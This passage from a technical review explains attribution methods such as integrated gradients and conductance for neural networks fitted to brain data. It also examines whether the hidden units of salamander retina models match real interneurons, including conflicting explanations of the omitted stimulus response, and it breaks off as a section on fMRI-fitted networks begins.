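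A neuron can also be fairly simple even if its receptive field changes. The stripes in the complex cell's gradient can be at any position, but the gradient is always a mixture of the same two filters. *Convolutional neural network models describe the encoding subspace of local circuits* (2024) uses this kind of relationship to connect networks fitted to auditory cortex with older models, which pass a sound through two or more filters and combine the results nonlinearly.

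### Dividing a response among stimulus elements

In the networks of Keshishian and colleagues, each element of the sound contributes its value times its gradient, and the contributions add up to the response. Thresholds break this rule. Take a model neuron that receives two inputs, a and b, and responds with

r = max(0, 2a + b − 1)

When a = b = 1, the response is 2. The gradient there is (2, 1), and multiplying it by the inputs gives contributions of 2 and 1. Their sum is 3, which is too large because the calculation ignores the threshold. When both inputs are zero, the neuron is below threshold and the gradient is zero, so using that gradient instead would give both inputs contributions of zero.

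Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, uses the gradients all the way between those two points. The researcher chooses a baseline stimulus x′, such as a blank screen, and moves in a straight line from it to the actual stimulus x. A number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the stimulus. The contribution of element i is its total change multiplied by its average gradient along the line:

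Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂r̂/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, both inputs equal α as α goes from zero to one. The neuron crosses its threshold when 3α = 1, so the gradient is (0, 0) for the first third of the line and (2, 1) for the remaining two thirds. The contributions are 2 · 2/3 = 4/3 for a and 1 · 2/3 = 2/3 for b, which sum to the response of 2.

The sum comes out right for any network with a gradient almost everywhere along the line. By the chain rule, the response changes at each step by the sum of every element's gradient times that element's movement. Adding up all the steps gives

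Σ Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (dr̂/dα) dα = r̂(x) − r̂(x′)

The contributions that integrated gradients assigns to the inputs sum to the difference between the response to the stimulus and the baseline response r̂(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. For a neuron that fires at 5 spikes per second to a blank screen, used as the baseline, and 20 to a photograph, the contributions sum to 15. If the baseline response is zero, they sum to the response itself. The networks of Keshishian and colleagues have no thresholds, so fading a sound in from silence does not change the gradient. Integrated gradients therefore gives the same answer as gradient times input for these networks.

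### Baselines and paths

The contributions depend on the baseline even when the baseline response stays the same. In the example, the neuron is also silent at a = 0, b = 1. Only a changes between this baseline and the stimulus, so a receives all the credit. The contributions also depend on the path taken from the original baseline. If a is raised first, the response rises from 0 to 1, and raising b then brings it to 2, so each input receives 1. If b is raised first, the response stays at 0 until a is raised, so a receives the full 2.

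| Method | Credit to a | Credit to b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the baseline times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the stimulus times input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Raise a, then b | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Raise b, then a | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average of the two orders | 3/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

The last row is the Shapley-Shubik method, which economists use to divide shared costs. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight-line path, which treats interchangeable inputs alike and needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations. They concede that the choice between the two answers can be "somewhat subjective".

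There is no general rule for choosing a baseline either, although an experiment may suggest one. If the experimenter shows a grey screen between photographs, attributions from a grey baseline measure how each pixel's departure from grey contributed to the response. Researchers can also average the attributions over many baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the contributions then sum to the response minus the mean response to the baselines. Averaging removes the dependence on a single image, but the researcher still has to choose the collection of baselines.

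### From pixels to hidden units

The same calculation works for any hidden layer. In the notation of *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022), the lower part of the network turns the stimulus into hidden values h = H(x), and the upper part turns those into the response G(h). As the stimulus moves along the line from the baseline, the hidden values move too, and unit j contributes

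Aⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂G/∂hⱼ) · (dhⱼ/dα) dα

At each step, this multiplies the change in the unit's activation by the unit's current influence on the response. The contributions of all the units in the layer add up to the total change in G, which is again r̂(x) − r̂(x′). The proof is the same as for pixels.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, derived this quantity differently. For a given hidden unit, they summed the part of each pixel's credit that passes through it and called the total the unit's conductance. Computing it this way was slow. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that this sum equals the shorter formula above, which ordinary gradient software can compute.

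Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, brought the method to a network fitted to the salamander retina. They attributed each response to the first hidden layer, measuring every unit before its nonlinearity. At that point the unit's value is a filter applied to the stimulus plus a constant, so it changes at a steady rate as the stimulus fades in from zero contrast. Its contribution then splits into two factors:

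Aⱼ = (filter output) × (average of ∂G/∂hⱼ along the path)

Tanaka and colleagues call the second factor the effective weight, and read a positive value as net excitation and a negative one as net inhibition. Interpreting a contribution requires both factors. For example, a unit with a filter output of −3 and an effective weight of −0.5 contributes +1.5, because the stimulus has reduced an inhibitory input.

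The first layer has 8 types of filter at 36 by 36 positions, or 10,368 units. When the whole screen flashes uniformly, units of the same type have the same filter output, so Tanaka and colleagues can add up their effective weights and work with 8 contributions. They then build a small network from the types that contribute most, to see how the retina might compute its response to the flashes. The sums are exact only if the network gives no response at zero contrast, which they assume.

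Contributions from hidden units can reveal parts of a computation that contributions from pixels cannot. Two networks that give the same response to every stimulus also have the same gradient at every stimulus, and so the same pixel attributions, however different their hidden layers are. Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists it among the standard axioms for attribution. It means that accidents of training don't affect pixel attributions unless they change the network's responses. But it also means that neither pixel attributions nor the changing filters of Keshishian and colleagues can show which hidden steps a network uses.

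Hidden-unit attributions do depend on those steps. In the complex cell with filter outputs of 3 and 4, integrated gradients from a blank image assigns 9 of the total response of 25 to one filter and 16 to the other. The equivalent pair of filters, with stripes shifted by an eighth of a cycle, receives 24.5 and 0.5. A researcher simplifying the second network might well discard the filter that supplies 2% of the response, but both filters in the first network are clearly necessary. Each set of attributions is correct for its own network, but the cell's responses cannot show which one applies to the brain.

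### Attribution and ablation

Ablating a unit means switching it off, or holding it at its baseline value, and measuring how the response changes. This change often differs from the unit's attribution. Suppose a and b in the threshold example are hidden units. Switching off a reduces the response from 2 to 0, and switching off b reduces it to 1. The two reductions add up to 3, although the response was only 2. Switching off both reduces it by 2, which matches the sum of the attributions. Shrikumar and colleagues state the general rule that contributions add up to the effect of ablating the whole layer, but not to the effect of ablating only some of its units.

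Redundant units create the opposite mismatch. If the response is min(1, h₁ + h₂) and both units are at 1, switching off either one changes nothing, while integrated gradients gives each a contribution of one half. The attribution shows that both units were involved, even though the network can do without either one. A unit can even receive a nonzero contribution when its value is the same for the baseline and the stimulus, so that holding it at its baseline value would change nothing. This happens if, along the path between them, the unit rises while its influence is strong and falls back while its influence is weak, because the rise then counts for more than the fall.

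Dhamdhere and colleagues measured the agreement in an image classifier with 5,484 filters. For each of 100 photographs, they took the ten filters that a method ranked highest and switched them off one at a time. The correlation with the resulting losses was 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for a filter's activity alone. Gradient times activity had the highest correlation, 0.92, but Dhamdhere and colleagues regard this as an artefact because switching off one unit at a time is itself a rough measurement of the gradient. In the threshold example the two agree perfectly, at 2 and 1. Conductance did find filters that mattered, since removing an average of 3.7 of them changed the classifier's answer.

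In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues reset the 10% of units that had moved furthest from their baseline values. They then compared the change in the output with the sum of the contributions each method assigned to those units. In the second layer, an older method called DeepLIFT had 43% less error than integrated gradients, and it ran much faster. But DeepLIFT depends on how a network is built, so it can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function.

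In neuroscience, the choice between attribution and ablation depends on the experiment that will follow. A drug that silences one type of retinal cell is an ablation. Its effect is best compared with the fitted network's response when the corresponding units are switched off, because a large attribution does not guarantee that switching off a unit will have a large effect.

### Attributions from untrained networks

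An attribution can look convincing without reflecting anything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back toward the input. An attribution map that depends on the learned weights should change completely. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

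Integrated gradients maps of a photograph of a bird still showed the bird after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. However, the signs of the contributions lost their correlation with the original signs almost as soon as the top layers changed. The bird remained visible because the method multiplies each gradient by the change in the pixel, so the map partly reproduces the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues saw a similar effect in networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels, whose maps still showed much of the shape of a handwritten digit.

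Hidden-unit contributions could mislead in the same way, because they also multiply a unit's change in activity by its influence. A strongly driven unit can rank high under almost any set of upper weights. Researchers can check for this by randomising the layers above the unit, or by refitting the network after shuffling which response belongs to which stimulus. If the same units still rank highest, the ranking reflects how strongly the stimulus drives them rather than what the network has learned about the neuron.

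Whether a method passes such a check depends partly on the images, so the result is not decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the tests on images with two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network differed from those for a random one. Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph, so artificial tasks with a known answer test a method more directly.

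### What a contribution does not predict

Researchers often want to know what would happen if they changed a pixel or a unit slightly, but the contributions assigned by a complete attribution method may not show this. For example, two model neurons could both be silent for a blank screen and fire 2 spikes to a grating at full contrast. The first neuron's response rises steadily with contrast, while the second's peaks at 5 spikes at half contrast and then declines. If contrast is the only input, any complete method must give it a contribution of +2 for both neurons. Yet reducing the contrast slightly from full would weaken the first neuron's response and strengthen the second's.

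Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, extended this to methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. This means that when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input receives the credit its own function would get alone. They proved that for any contribution and any behaviour near the stimulus, a sufficiently flexible class of networks contains a network with both. A researcher who sees only the contribution therefore has no guarantee of inferring the local behaviour better than by guessing. In the worst case, a rule that recognises 70% of rising responses also mislabels at least 70% of falling ones as rising.

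The theorem allows for contrived networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ordinary ones on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images. Integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test of whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the input affected the output at all. Plain gradients did better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. The image tests treated single pixels as inputs, and a pixel usually matters little alone, so they are weaker evidence about contributions summed over a whole class of hidden units.

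These results limit what can be inferred from Tanaka and colleagues' effective weights. A positive weight means that the unit had an excitatory effect on average as the stimulus faded in from grey, but at full contrast that effect may have disappeared or reversed. The plain gradient correctly describes the effect of very small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with altered inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether a model is sensitive to any of ten inputs. That many runs would be impractical with an animal but are easy with a fitted network.

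The problem is also smaller near the output. If the last hidden layer feeds a weighted sum, each unit's contribution is its weight times its change in activity, and this predicts the effect of any further change. In the core-and-readout networks, only the output curve makes this prediction inexact. Attributions to the last layer of the core are therefore fairly safe to interpret, but those to earlier layers need the additional runs.

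### Attribution with a guarantee

In *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning*, Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues (2025) proved that an attribution method can recover true dependencies in neural data under certain conditions. Their network maps recorded activity to the variables behind it, the reverse of an encoding model. They assume that a few variables z, such as an animal's position, produce the neurons' activity x through an unknown function g, and that different values of z always produce different activity.

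They train a network f so that its outputs are similar for moments that are close in time or have similar labels, and different for other moments. If the variables change over time in the way the theory assumes, the data are unlimited and the training finds the best solution, the network recovers the variables up to a linear mixture:

f(g(z)) = Bz

The matrix B mixes variables only within a group, such as the two coordinates of a position. Taking derivatives of both sides gives J_f · J_g = B, where J_f and J_g are the tables of derivatives of f and g. The goal is to find J_g, which shows how each neuron depends on each variable, but many tables J_f satisfy the equation. Schneider and colleagues therefore penalize the size of J_f during training. The smallest solution has a pseudo-inverse (the nearest equivalent of an inverse for a non-square table) equal to J_g · B⁻¹. Since B⁻¹ also mixes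 variables only within groups, a neuron that does not depend on a group has zeros for that group in the pseudo-inverse.

The guarantee covers which groups of variables affect which neurons, but not how strongly. In the simulated data, for instance, one group of variables drives all 50 neurons and another drives only 25, and the method is meant to find the 25 neurons that the second group does not affect. According to the theory, if a label is unrelated to the activity, the training loss also cannot fall below the value for guessing, so a researcher can tell that the label is meaningless and the attributions should not be interpreted.

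This proof does not extend to the hidden units of a fitted network. It relies on training that ties each group of outputs to particular variables, through labels or through how the variables change over time. Training on a neuron's responses constrains only the final output, so the hidden units can take any values that produce it. Recordings from the cells between the stimulus and that neuron could constrain the hidden units as well, and physiologists can make such recordings in the retina.

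## Do the hidden units of retina models match real interneurons?

The retina is a good place to compare hidden units with real cells because its circuit is short and physiologists can record from each stage. Photoreceptors turn light into electrical signals and pass them to bipolar cells, which excite ganglion cells. Ganglion cell fibres form the optic nerve, so the brain receives only the spikes of these cells. Amacrine cells, most of them inhibitory, take input from bipolar cells and act on ganglion cells, on the output terminals of bipolar cells and on one another. ON cells respond when light increases, and OFF cells when it decreases.

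Bipolar and amacrine cells are interneurons, meaning they lie between the circuit's input and output. A network fitted to ganglion cells is trained without any interneuron recordings. If its hidden units respond like bipolar and amacrine cells, the match supports a claim about representation that the fit alone cannot. The best evidence of this kind comes from salamanders.

### A three-layer model of the salamander retina

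McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, fitted convolutional networks to the responses of tiger salamander ganglion cells. Accuracy improved with added layers up to three, then levelled off. A network with about 150,000 parameters, trained on 25 minutes of recording, predicted new responses better than a linear-nonlinear model with about 4,000 parameters trained on the full 60 minutes. At any moment, some of the network's hidden units responded positively and others negatively, and the network produced brief, well-timed bursts by following excitation closely with inhibition. Physiologists think the retina times its spikes in a similar way.

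Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) compared hidden units with real interneurons in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*. They gave their network three layers because signals in the retina pass through three strong thresholds: at the output of bipolar cells, at the output of amacrine cells, and where ganglion cells fire spikes. The input is the most recent 400 milliseconds of a film, with each frame divided into 50 by 50 squares. The first hidden layer has eight types of unit, each repeated at 36 by 36 positions, and the second has eight more types, each at 26 by 26. In the third layer, each ganglion cell has a separate weight for each of the 5,408 units in the second hidden layer.

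The researchers showed isolated retinas photographs for about 50 minutes. The view changed every second and jittered in between, as it does when an eye drifts. They recorded 26 ganglion cells from three retinas and trained one network per retina. They tested the networks on a minute of new scenes, repeated 5 to 10 times.

The networks predicted the average responses much better than linear-nonlinear models did, even when those models also used the cell's own recent spikes. The networks' accuracy approached the reliability of the cells, which the researchers measured by correlating a cell's average response in one set of repeats with its average in another. This reliability is fairly low with so few repeats and would rise with more. The researchers left out cells whose reliability was below 0.3. Of the 26 they kept, 25 were OFF types, including 17 that also respond to light increases.

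### Matching units to recorded cells

Maheswaranathan and colleagues had voltage recordings from 43 interneurons in retinas that the networks had not been fitted to. Seven were bipolar cells, 26 were amacrine cells and 10 could have been either. The stimulus in each recording was a checkerboard whose squares changed at random every 33 milliseconds.

The researchers showed the same checkerboard to a fitted network and read out every hidden unit after its filter but before its threshold. They chose this point because the electrode measures the voltage in the cell body, and a bipolar cell applies its strong threshold later, at its output. They then correlated the recording with all 16 types of unit at every position and kept the best match, without adjusting any weights to improve it. Studies of higher visual areas often match a neuron with a weighted mixture of many units, and a mixture can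 fit well even when no single unit resembles the neuron.

Each recorded interneuron correlated strongly with one type of unit, in one small region of the image. Their receptive fields also looked alike, with an excitatory or inhibitory centre and an opposing surround, though the surrounds were consistently stronger in the network.

The researchers judged the matches against how well one real interneuron predicts another. They could not compare recordings directly, because each cell had been in a different place relative to the checkerboard. Instead, they fitted a model to each interneuron, shifted the stimulus to line up the cells, and compared one cell's recording with the model of another. An interneuron's best match among the other interneurons was about as good as its best match in the network.

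The resemblance is also unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Networks trained from different random weights had similar hidden units, which matched the interneurons about equally well. The units that best matched real cells also tended to reappear in networks fitted to other retinas. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues varied the number of unit types, the first types to emerge resembled recorded interneurons.

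### How much the match proves

Picking the best match inflates the correlation, because the two hidden layers together contain 15,776 units. If the correlations of unrelated units were spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of that many independent units would reach about 0.2 by chance. Neighbouring units overlap, so the effective number of independent units is smaller. The good matches also clustered in one place, whereas chance matches would be scattered across the image.

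A more serious concern is that most retinal cells have centre-surround filters, and theories of efficient coding predict these filters without any recordings. A generic set of them, including ON and OFF, fast and slow, might match many of the 43 interneurons fairly well. Comparing the fitted units with such a set would show how much of the match comes from the ganglion cell data.

The benchmark is also lenient, because it gives the best possible correlation only if the sample contains a second cell of the same type. The retina has more than 50 types of interneuron, so some of the 43 cells probably had no counterpart in the sample. Errors in the model fitted to each interneuron lower the benchmark further. Most of the cells were OFF cells, which the laboratory had recorded for other studies, so the comparison provides little evidence about ON interneurons.

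The random checkerboard also limits the test. Before its threshold, a first-layer unit is just a linear filter, so a high correlation mainly shows that the cell and the unit filter the checkerboard similarly. They could still respond differently to natural scenes. In their review *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, Virgili and Marre (2025) note that different types of ganglion cell can respond similarly to simple stimuli but differently to natural ones.

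A hidden unit can also respond like an amacrine cell without being connected like one. It can excite some targets and inhibit others, while a retinal cell usually has only one kind of effect. All signals in the network pass through the second layer, while real bipolar cells also contact ganglion cells directly. Some amacrine cells matched units in the first layer, which would correspond only to bipolar cells if the network were interpreted simply. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore do not equate either layer with a class of cell.

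The units a network learns also depend on its architecture. *Unraveling neural coding of dynamic natural visual scenes* (2021) fitted networks to simulated ganglion cells whose inputs were known. The first-layer filters matched those inputs better in a network with recurrent connections than in a purely feedforward one. So even if a network learns the same units from different random starting weights, another architecture may learn different ones.

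Still, independent evidence supports reading the early stages of such models. *Mapping nonlinear receptive field structure in primate retina at single cone resolution* (2015) describes stimulating individual cone photoreceptors and fitting a layered model to one type of primate ganglion cell. The model's intermediate parts were consistent with the known anatomy of the bipolar cells that feed this type. Together with the salamander matches, this makes it reasonable to believe that fitted networks can recover filters that real interneurons use. It is harder to show that the networks combine these filters as the retina does.

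### Known responses that emerged from natural scenes

Maheswaranathan and colleagues next tested whether the networks reproduce effects that physiologists discovered with artificial stimuli. They compared networks trained on natural scenes with networks trained on random checkerboards. The natural-scene networks reproduced all seven effects in the table, although their training data contained no flash trains or moving bars.

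| Effect | What the ganglion cells do | In networks trained on checkerboards |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted stimulus response | Fire a burst when a regular series of flashes misses one | Greatly reduced |
| Latency coding | Respond sooner to stronger flashes | Greatly reduced |
| Contrast adaptation | Respond faster and less sensitively to strong flicker | Greatly reduced |
| Motion reversal | Fire together when a moving bar turns back | Reduced |
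| Polarity reversal | Switch briefly between preferring light and dark | Reduced |
| Motion anticipation | Shift their activity ahead in the direction a bar is moving | Slightly reduced |
| Frequency doubling | Respond twice per cycle when the stripes of a grating swap brightness | Similar |

To see why the checkerboard networks fell short, the researchers calculated how much each of the eight types of first-layer unit contributed to each response. Checkerboards mostly produced one pattern of contributions, while natural scenes produced several. The patterns behind the omitted stimulus response, latency coding and contrast adaptation were within the range produced by natural scenes but outside the range produced by checkerboards.

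The networks trained on natural scenes did not reproduce one of the tested effects, object motion sensitivity. Some ganglion cells respond when an object moves against its background but not when the whole scene moves together, as it does during an eye movement. In the training film, each photograph jittered as a whole, so nothing moved against a background. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore trained new networks on responses to films of swimming fish. These networks showed object motion sensitivity, with values in the range measured in real cells.

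The researchers conclude that a network cannot capture a computation that its training stimuli do not engage. This is a useful warning about negative results, because a network may lack a computation only because its training film did not engage it. But it is hard to predict which computations a film will engage. For example, training on still photographs, which contain no regular flashes, was enough for a network to reproduce the omitted stimulus response.

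Ding, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes*, added noise to a version of the three-layer network and calculated which small changes to a jittering photograph its ganglion cells would signal most reliably. The network's nonlinear steps made local motion easier to detect and motion of the whole scene harder to detect, which the researchers link to object motion sensitivity. So a network trained on jittering photographs may have part of the computation even if it fails the standard test with gratings. This conclusion is based on the model, and recordings would have to confirm it.

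Other studies have tested retina networks on new stimuli in the same tissue. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* (2022) added small disturbances to photographs and measured how they changed the responses of ganglion cells. The features a cell preferred depended on the photograph. A convolutional network fitted only to undisturbed photographs predicted this dependence, which is good evidence that it had learned the cells' selectivity. Predictions across very different stimuli are less reliable. *Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina* (2024) found that no type of model accurately predicted responses to natural films after training on white noise, or to white noise after training on natural films.

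### Reducing the network to a few pathways

A network can reproduce an effect without explaining it, so Tanaka and colleagues used the hidden-unit attributions described in the previous section to look for the few pathways behind four of the effects. For flashes that fill the screen, they added up the contributions from each type of unit, which reduced the 10,368 contributions to a response to 8. A moving bar looks the same along its length but not in the direction it moves, so they added up contributions only along its length, leaving 8 types at 36 positions, or 288 contributions.

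The omitted stimulus response is the most interesting case because its mechanism was unknown. If flashes come regularly at 6 to 12 per second and one is missing, some ganglion cells fire a large burst. When the interval between flashes grows from 100 to 150 milliseconds, the time from the last flash to the burst also grows by about 50 milliseconds. The burst therefore comes at the same delay after the missing flash was due, so the retina must somehow retain the interval.

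Tanaka and colleagues traced the effect to three types of unit. An OFF type produced the small responses to the flashes themselves. Two ON types produced the burst, and their different timing set its peak:

- One ON type has a filter that peaks early and has a long tail. It adds up several recent flashes, so it contributes more when the flashes come quickly.
- The other ON type has a filter that peaks late and then falls off sharply. It responds only to the last flash, so its contribution hardly depends on the rhythm.

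Suppose the early contribution peaks 120 milliseconds after the last flash and the late one at 180, and both are broad enough to merge into a single burst. If the contributions are equal, the burst peaks at 150 milliseconds. If slower flashes remove the early contribution, the peak moves to 180. The network can therefore time the burst without storing the interval. An earlier model with one ON and one OFF pathway could shift the start of the burst but not its peak.

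The response to motion reversal similarly requires two types of unit with different roles. When a moving bar reverses direction within 110 micrometres of the centre of a ganglion cell's receptive field, the cell fires a burst at a fixed delay after the reversal. One type of unit produces the burst, because its effect on the ganglion cell changes sign as the bar reverses. By itself, it would respond later to more distant reversals. A second type keeps the delay fixed by adding inhibition that grows with distance and cuts off the late part of the response.

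Inhibition also explains motion anticipation in the network. A ganglion cell starts responding before a bar reaches the centre of its receptive field, and inhibition then suppresses the response on the trailing side. The peak of activity across the population therefore moves forward. This fits recordings from 25 goldfish ganglion cells in *General features of the retinal connectome determine the computation of motion anticipation* (Johnston and Lagnado, 2015). The response to a flashed bar peaked 62 milliseconds after the flash, but the response to a moving bar peaked 46 milliseconds before the bar reached the centre. Johnston and Lagnado ruled out changes in the strength of excitatory transmission as the cause.

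However, such agreement is weak evidence for any particular circuit. *Distinct inhibitory connectivity motifs could trigger distinct forms of anticipation* (2026), a modelling study, argues that different patterns of inhibitory wiring can each produce anticipation. *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species* (2026) shows that a model trained on prediction, without any neural recordings, can even acquire motion-sensitive units like those in the retina.

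### Two accounts from the same group

Maheswaranathan and colleagues, whose team included Tanaka, repeated the attribution analysis four years later. Two of the four explanations changed.

| Effect | Tanaka and colleagues, 2019 | Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted stimulus response | One OFF and two ON pathways | Two OFF pathways and one ON |
| Latency coding | Fast OFF excitation, cut short by slow ON inhibition | Excitation and inhibition within both the ON and the OFF pathways |
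| Motion reversal | Inhibition cuts off late excitation and fixes the delay | The same |
| Motion anticipation | Inhibition suppresses the trailing side | Broadly the same, with excitation and inhibition largely overlapping in time |

The 2019 and 2023 papers explain the omitted stimulus response in broadly the same way. Both describe three pathways, and the peak moves because the balance between two of them depends on the rhythm of the stimulus. In the 2023 paper, the researchers tested this explanation by building a small network with only three pathways, whose outputs are summed and passed through a threshold, and it reproduced the main features of the effect. But the two pathways behind the burst were both ON in 2019, while in 2023 one was ON and the other OFF.

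Part of the difference may lie in the labels. Tanaka and colleagues call a unit ON if its overall effect is to make the ganglion cell fire more when the light increases. In their analysis of latency coding, Maheswaranathan and colleagues classify units by their filters alone. These labels differ for a unit that has an OFF filter and inhibits the ganglion cell. More light reduces the unit's activity, which weakens its inhibition and makes the ganglion cell fire more, so the unit is ON by its effect but OFF by its filter. In a real retina, the ON label suggests a bipolar cell that excites the ganglion cell, while the OFF label suggests an amacrine cell that stops inhibiting it, and a physiologist would need different drugs to test these two possibilities.

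The change in the explanation of latency coding is more revealing, because Tanaka and colleagues had offered their original explanation's agreement with earlier work as validation of their method. Their network seemed to reproduce an existing theory in which delayed ON inhibition cuts off OFF excitation, and more so for strong flashes. They described this theory as consistent with all the experimental facts. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found latency coding within each pathway separately, and pointed out that in the original drug experiments, OFF responses still showed latency coding after the ON pathway was blocked. They argue that their explanation fits those results better than the old theory does.

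The 2023 account may well be the better one. But if the method could appear to confirm a theory and later replace it, agreement with existing theory is not much of a safeguard. The stability checks on the hidden units show that similar filters reappear from one network to the next, but not whether each network uses them in the same way.

### Blocking amacrine cells in a real retina

Both papers offered their account of the omitted stimulus response as a hypothesis for experiments to test. In a relevant test, Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells*, showed isolated mouse retinas series of 12 dark flashes at 6 to 16 per second. Of 143 ON ganglion cells that responded after the flashes ended, 40 also adjusted the timing of that response according to the flash rhythm.

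Ebert and colleagues then applied strychnine, a drug that blocks the inhibitory transmitter glycine and therefore the output of one group of amacrine cells. They measured the effect as a slope, the change in the burst's delay after the last flash divided by the change in the interval between flashes. A slope of 1 means that the burst shifts by the same amount as the expected time of the missing flash. In the 12 cells they analysed, the average slope fell from 1.13 to 0.07. With the drug, the cells still fired after the flashes stopped, but lengthening the interval by 50 milliseconds delayed the burst by only about 4 milliseconds.

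This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 account if the two ON pathways are excitatory bipolar cells, as Tanaka and colleagues proposed. Ebert and colleagues suggest that those pathways mix the properties of bipolar and amacrine cells, which would be possible in a network whose units can both excite and inhibit. The hidden units' resemblance to interneurons is not enough to simulate strychnine in the network, because that requires knowing which units stand for amacrine cells that release glycine, and correlations with recorded voltages do not identify them.

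Ebert and colleagues propose a different mechanism based on synaptic depression, in which a synapse weakens with use. Each dark flash excites an OFF amacrine cell, which inhibits the ganglion cell and delays its burst. The strength of this inhibition depends on n, the fraction of transmitter still available at the synapse. In simplified form,

dn/dt = k · (1 − n) − r · n

where k is the rate of recovery and r is the rate of release caused by the flashes. Under steady stimulation, n settles at k / (k + r). Their model uses a recovery rate of 10 per second. If slow flashes cause an average release rate of 1.1 per second, n settles at 0.90. If fast flashes raise the rate to 4.3, it settles at 0.70. These values give roughly the 10% and 30% reductions in inhibition that the full model produces. Slow flashes thus leave the inhibition strong and the burst late, while fast flashes weaken the inhibition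 and bring the burst forward.

The drug experiment shows that glycine is needed for the timing, at least in mice. The role of depression in this mechanism is less certain, because no method can remove it without also changing the strength of the inhibition. In the model, fixing the synapse's strength lowered the slope from 1.13 to 0.31, but the researchers had chosen the synapse's settings by hand to give a slope of 1. They also predicted that the slope would fall to 0.63 after only 5 flashes, because the synapse would not have settled by then. In the recordings the slope did fall, from 0.84 to 0.69, but the change in delay was not statistically significant at any single flash rate.

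Virgili and Marre cite this case as an example of how mechanistic insights from a deep network "can be misleading", even when the network reproduces the effect. Marre also co-wrote the mouse study. Their warning is fair, but the mouse experiment does not directly refute the salamander network, because the two species may use different circuits. In an earlier salamander study, the burst survived when amacrine inhibition was blocked, but the study did not test whether the timing still followed the rhythm. Repeating the strychnine experiment in salamanders would be the most direct test. Even in mice, the specific cells involved remain unidentified, according to *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop* (2025), a review of amacrine cells.

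The three-layer network could not have learned the depression mechanism, because its synapses do not change with use and its input covers only 400 milliseconds. Some mouse cells fired their burst as late as 483 milliseconds after the last flash, when the network's input would no longer contain any flashes.

Later networks have longer memories, though McIntosh and colleagues had already added a recurrent layer with a 10-second history. This version predicted responses to natural scenes no better than the original network, but it adapted to changes in contrast over several seconds, so the prediction score did not reflect the difference. Ding, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *A mechanistically interpretable model of the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, used a more biological design, adding model synapses to the outputs of the first layer. Each synapse moves between a resting state, an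 active state and two inactive states. One inactive state fills and empties slowly, so less transmitter is available for seconds after contrast rises. The network reproduced both fast and slow contrast adaptation.

The synapses that weaken in this network roughly correspond to the outputs of bipolar cells, whereas Ebert and colleagues place the depression at the output of an amacrine cell. They also tried a simpler model with depression in the bipolar cells. It too made the burst's timing follow that of the flashes, but they rejected it because it did not fit their results with strychnine or with flashes of varied brightness. Fitting a network only to responses to ordinary flash trains would not provide this evidence for choosing between the two sites.

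## What do networks fitted to human fMRI learn inside?

In the retina, physiologists can compare a network's hidden units with recordings from interneurons. Nobody can record from every processing stage in a healthy human brain, but fMRI measures all the visual areas at once. Researchers can therefore assign each area its own layer of a network, or its own network, and see whether the learned features differ between areas as physiologists would expect. Because a voxel pools so many neurons, a hidden unit can at best resemble what the neurons in a patch of cortex have in common.

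### One layer for each area

Seeliger, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end neural system identification with neural information flow*, fitted a network to fMRI recordings of one man watching 30 episodes of *Doctor Who*, almost 23 hours in all. The scanner measured his whole brain every 0.7 seconds. For the test data, he watched seven short films from the same series more than 20 times each, and the researchers averaged his responses across the repeats.

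The film first passes through one small filter that stands for the retina and the thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex. Layers for V1, V2 and V3 follow in that order. The V3 layer feeds two parallel layers, one for MT, an area sensitive to motion, and one for the fusiform face area (FFA), which responds more to faces than to other objects. The network predicts each voxel using only the layer for that voxel's area. Training minimises the squared error summed over all five areas, so a poor prediction in FFA also changes the filters in the V1 layer.

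The readout extends the "what" and "where" design of Klindt and colleagues with a "when". For one voxel, the prediction is

r̂ = b + Σ w(c) · h(τ) · m(x, y) · N(c, τ, x, y)

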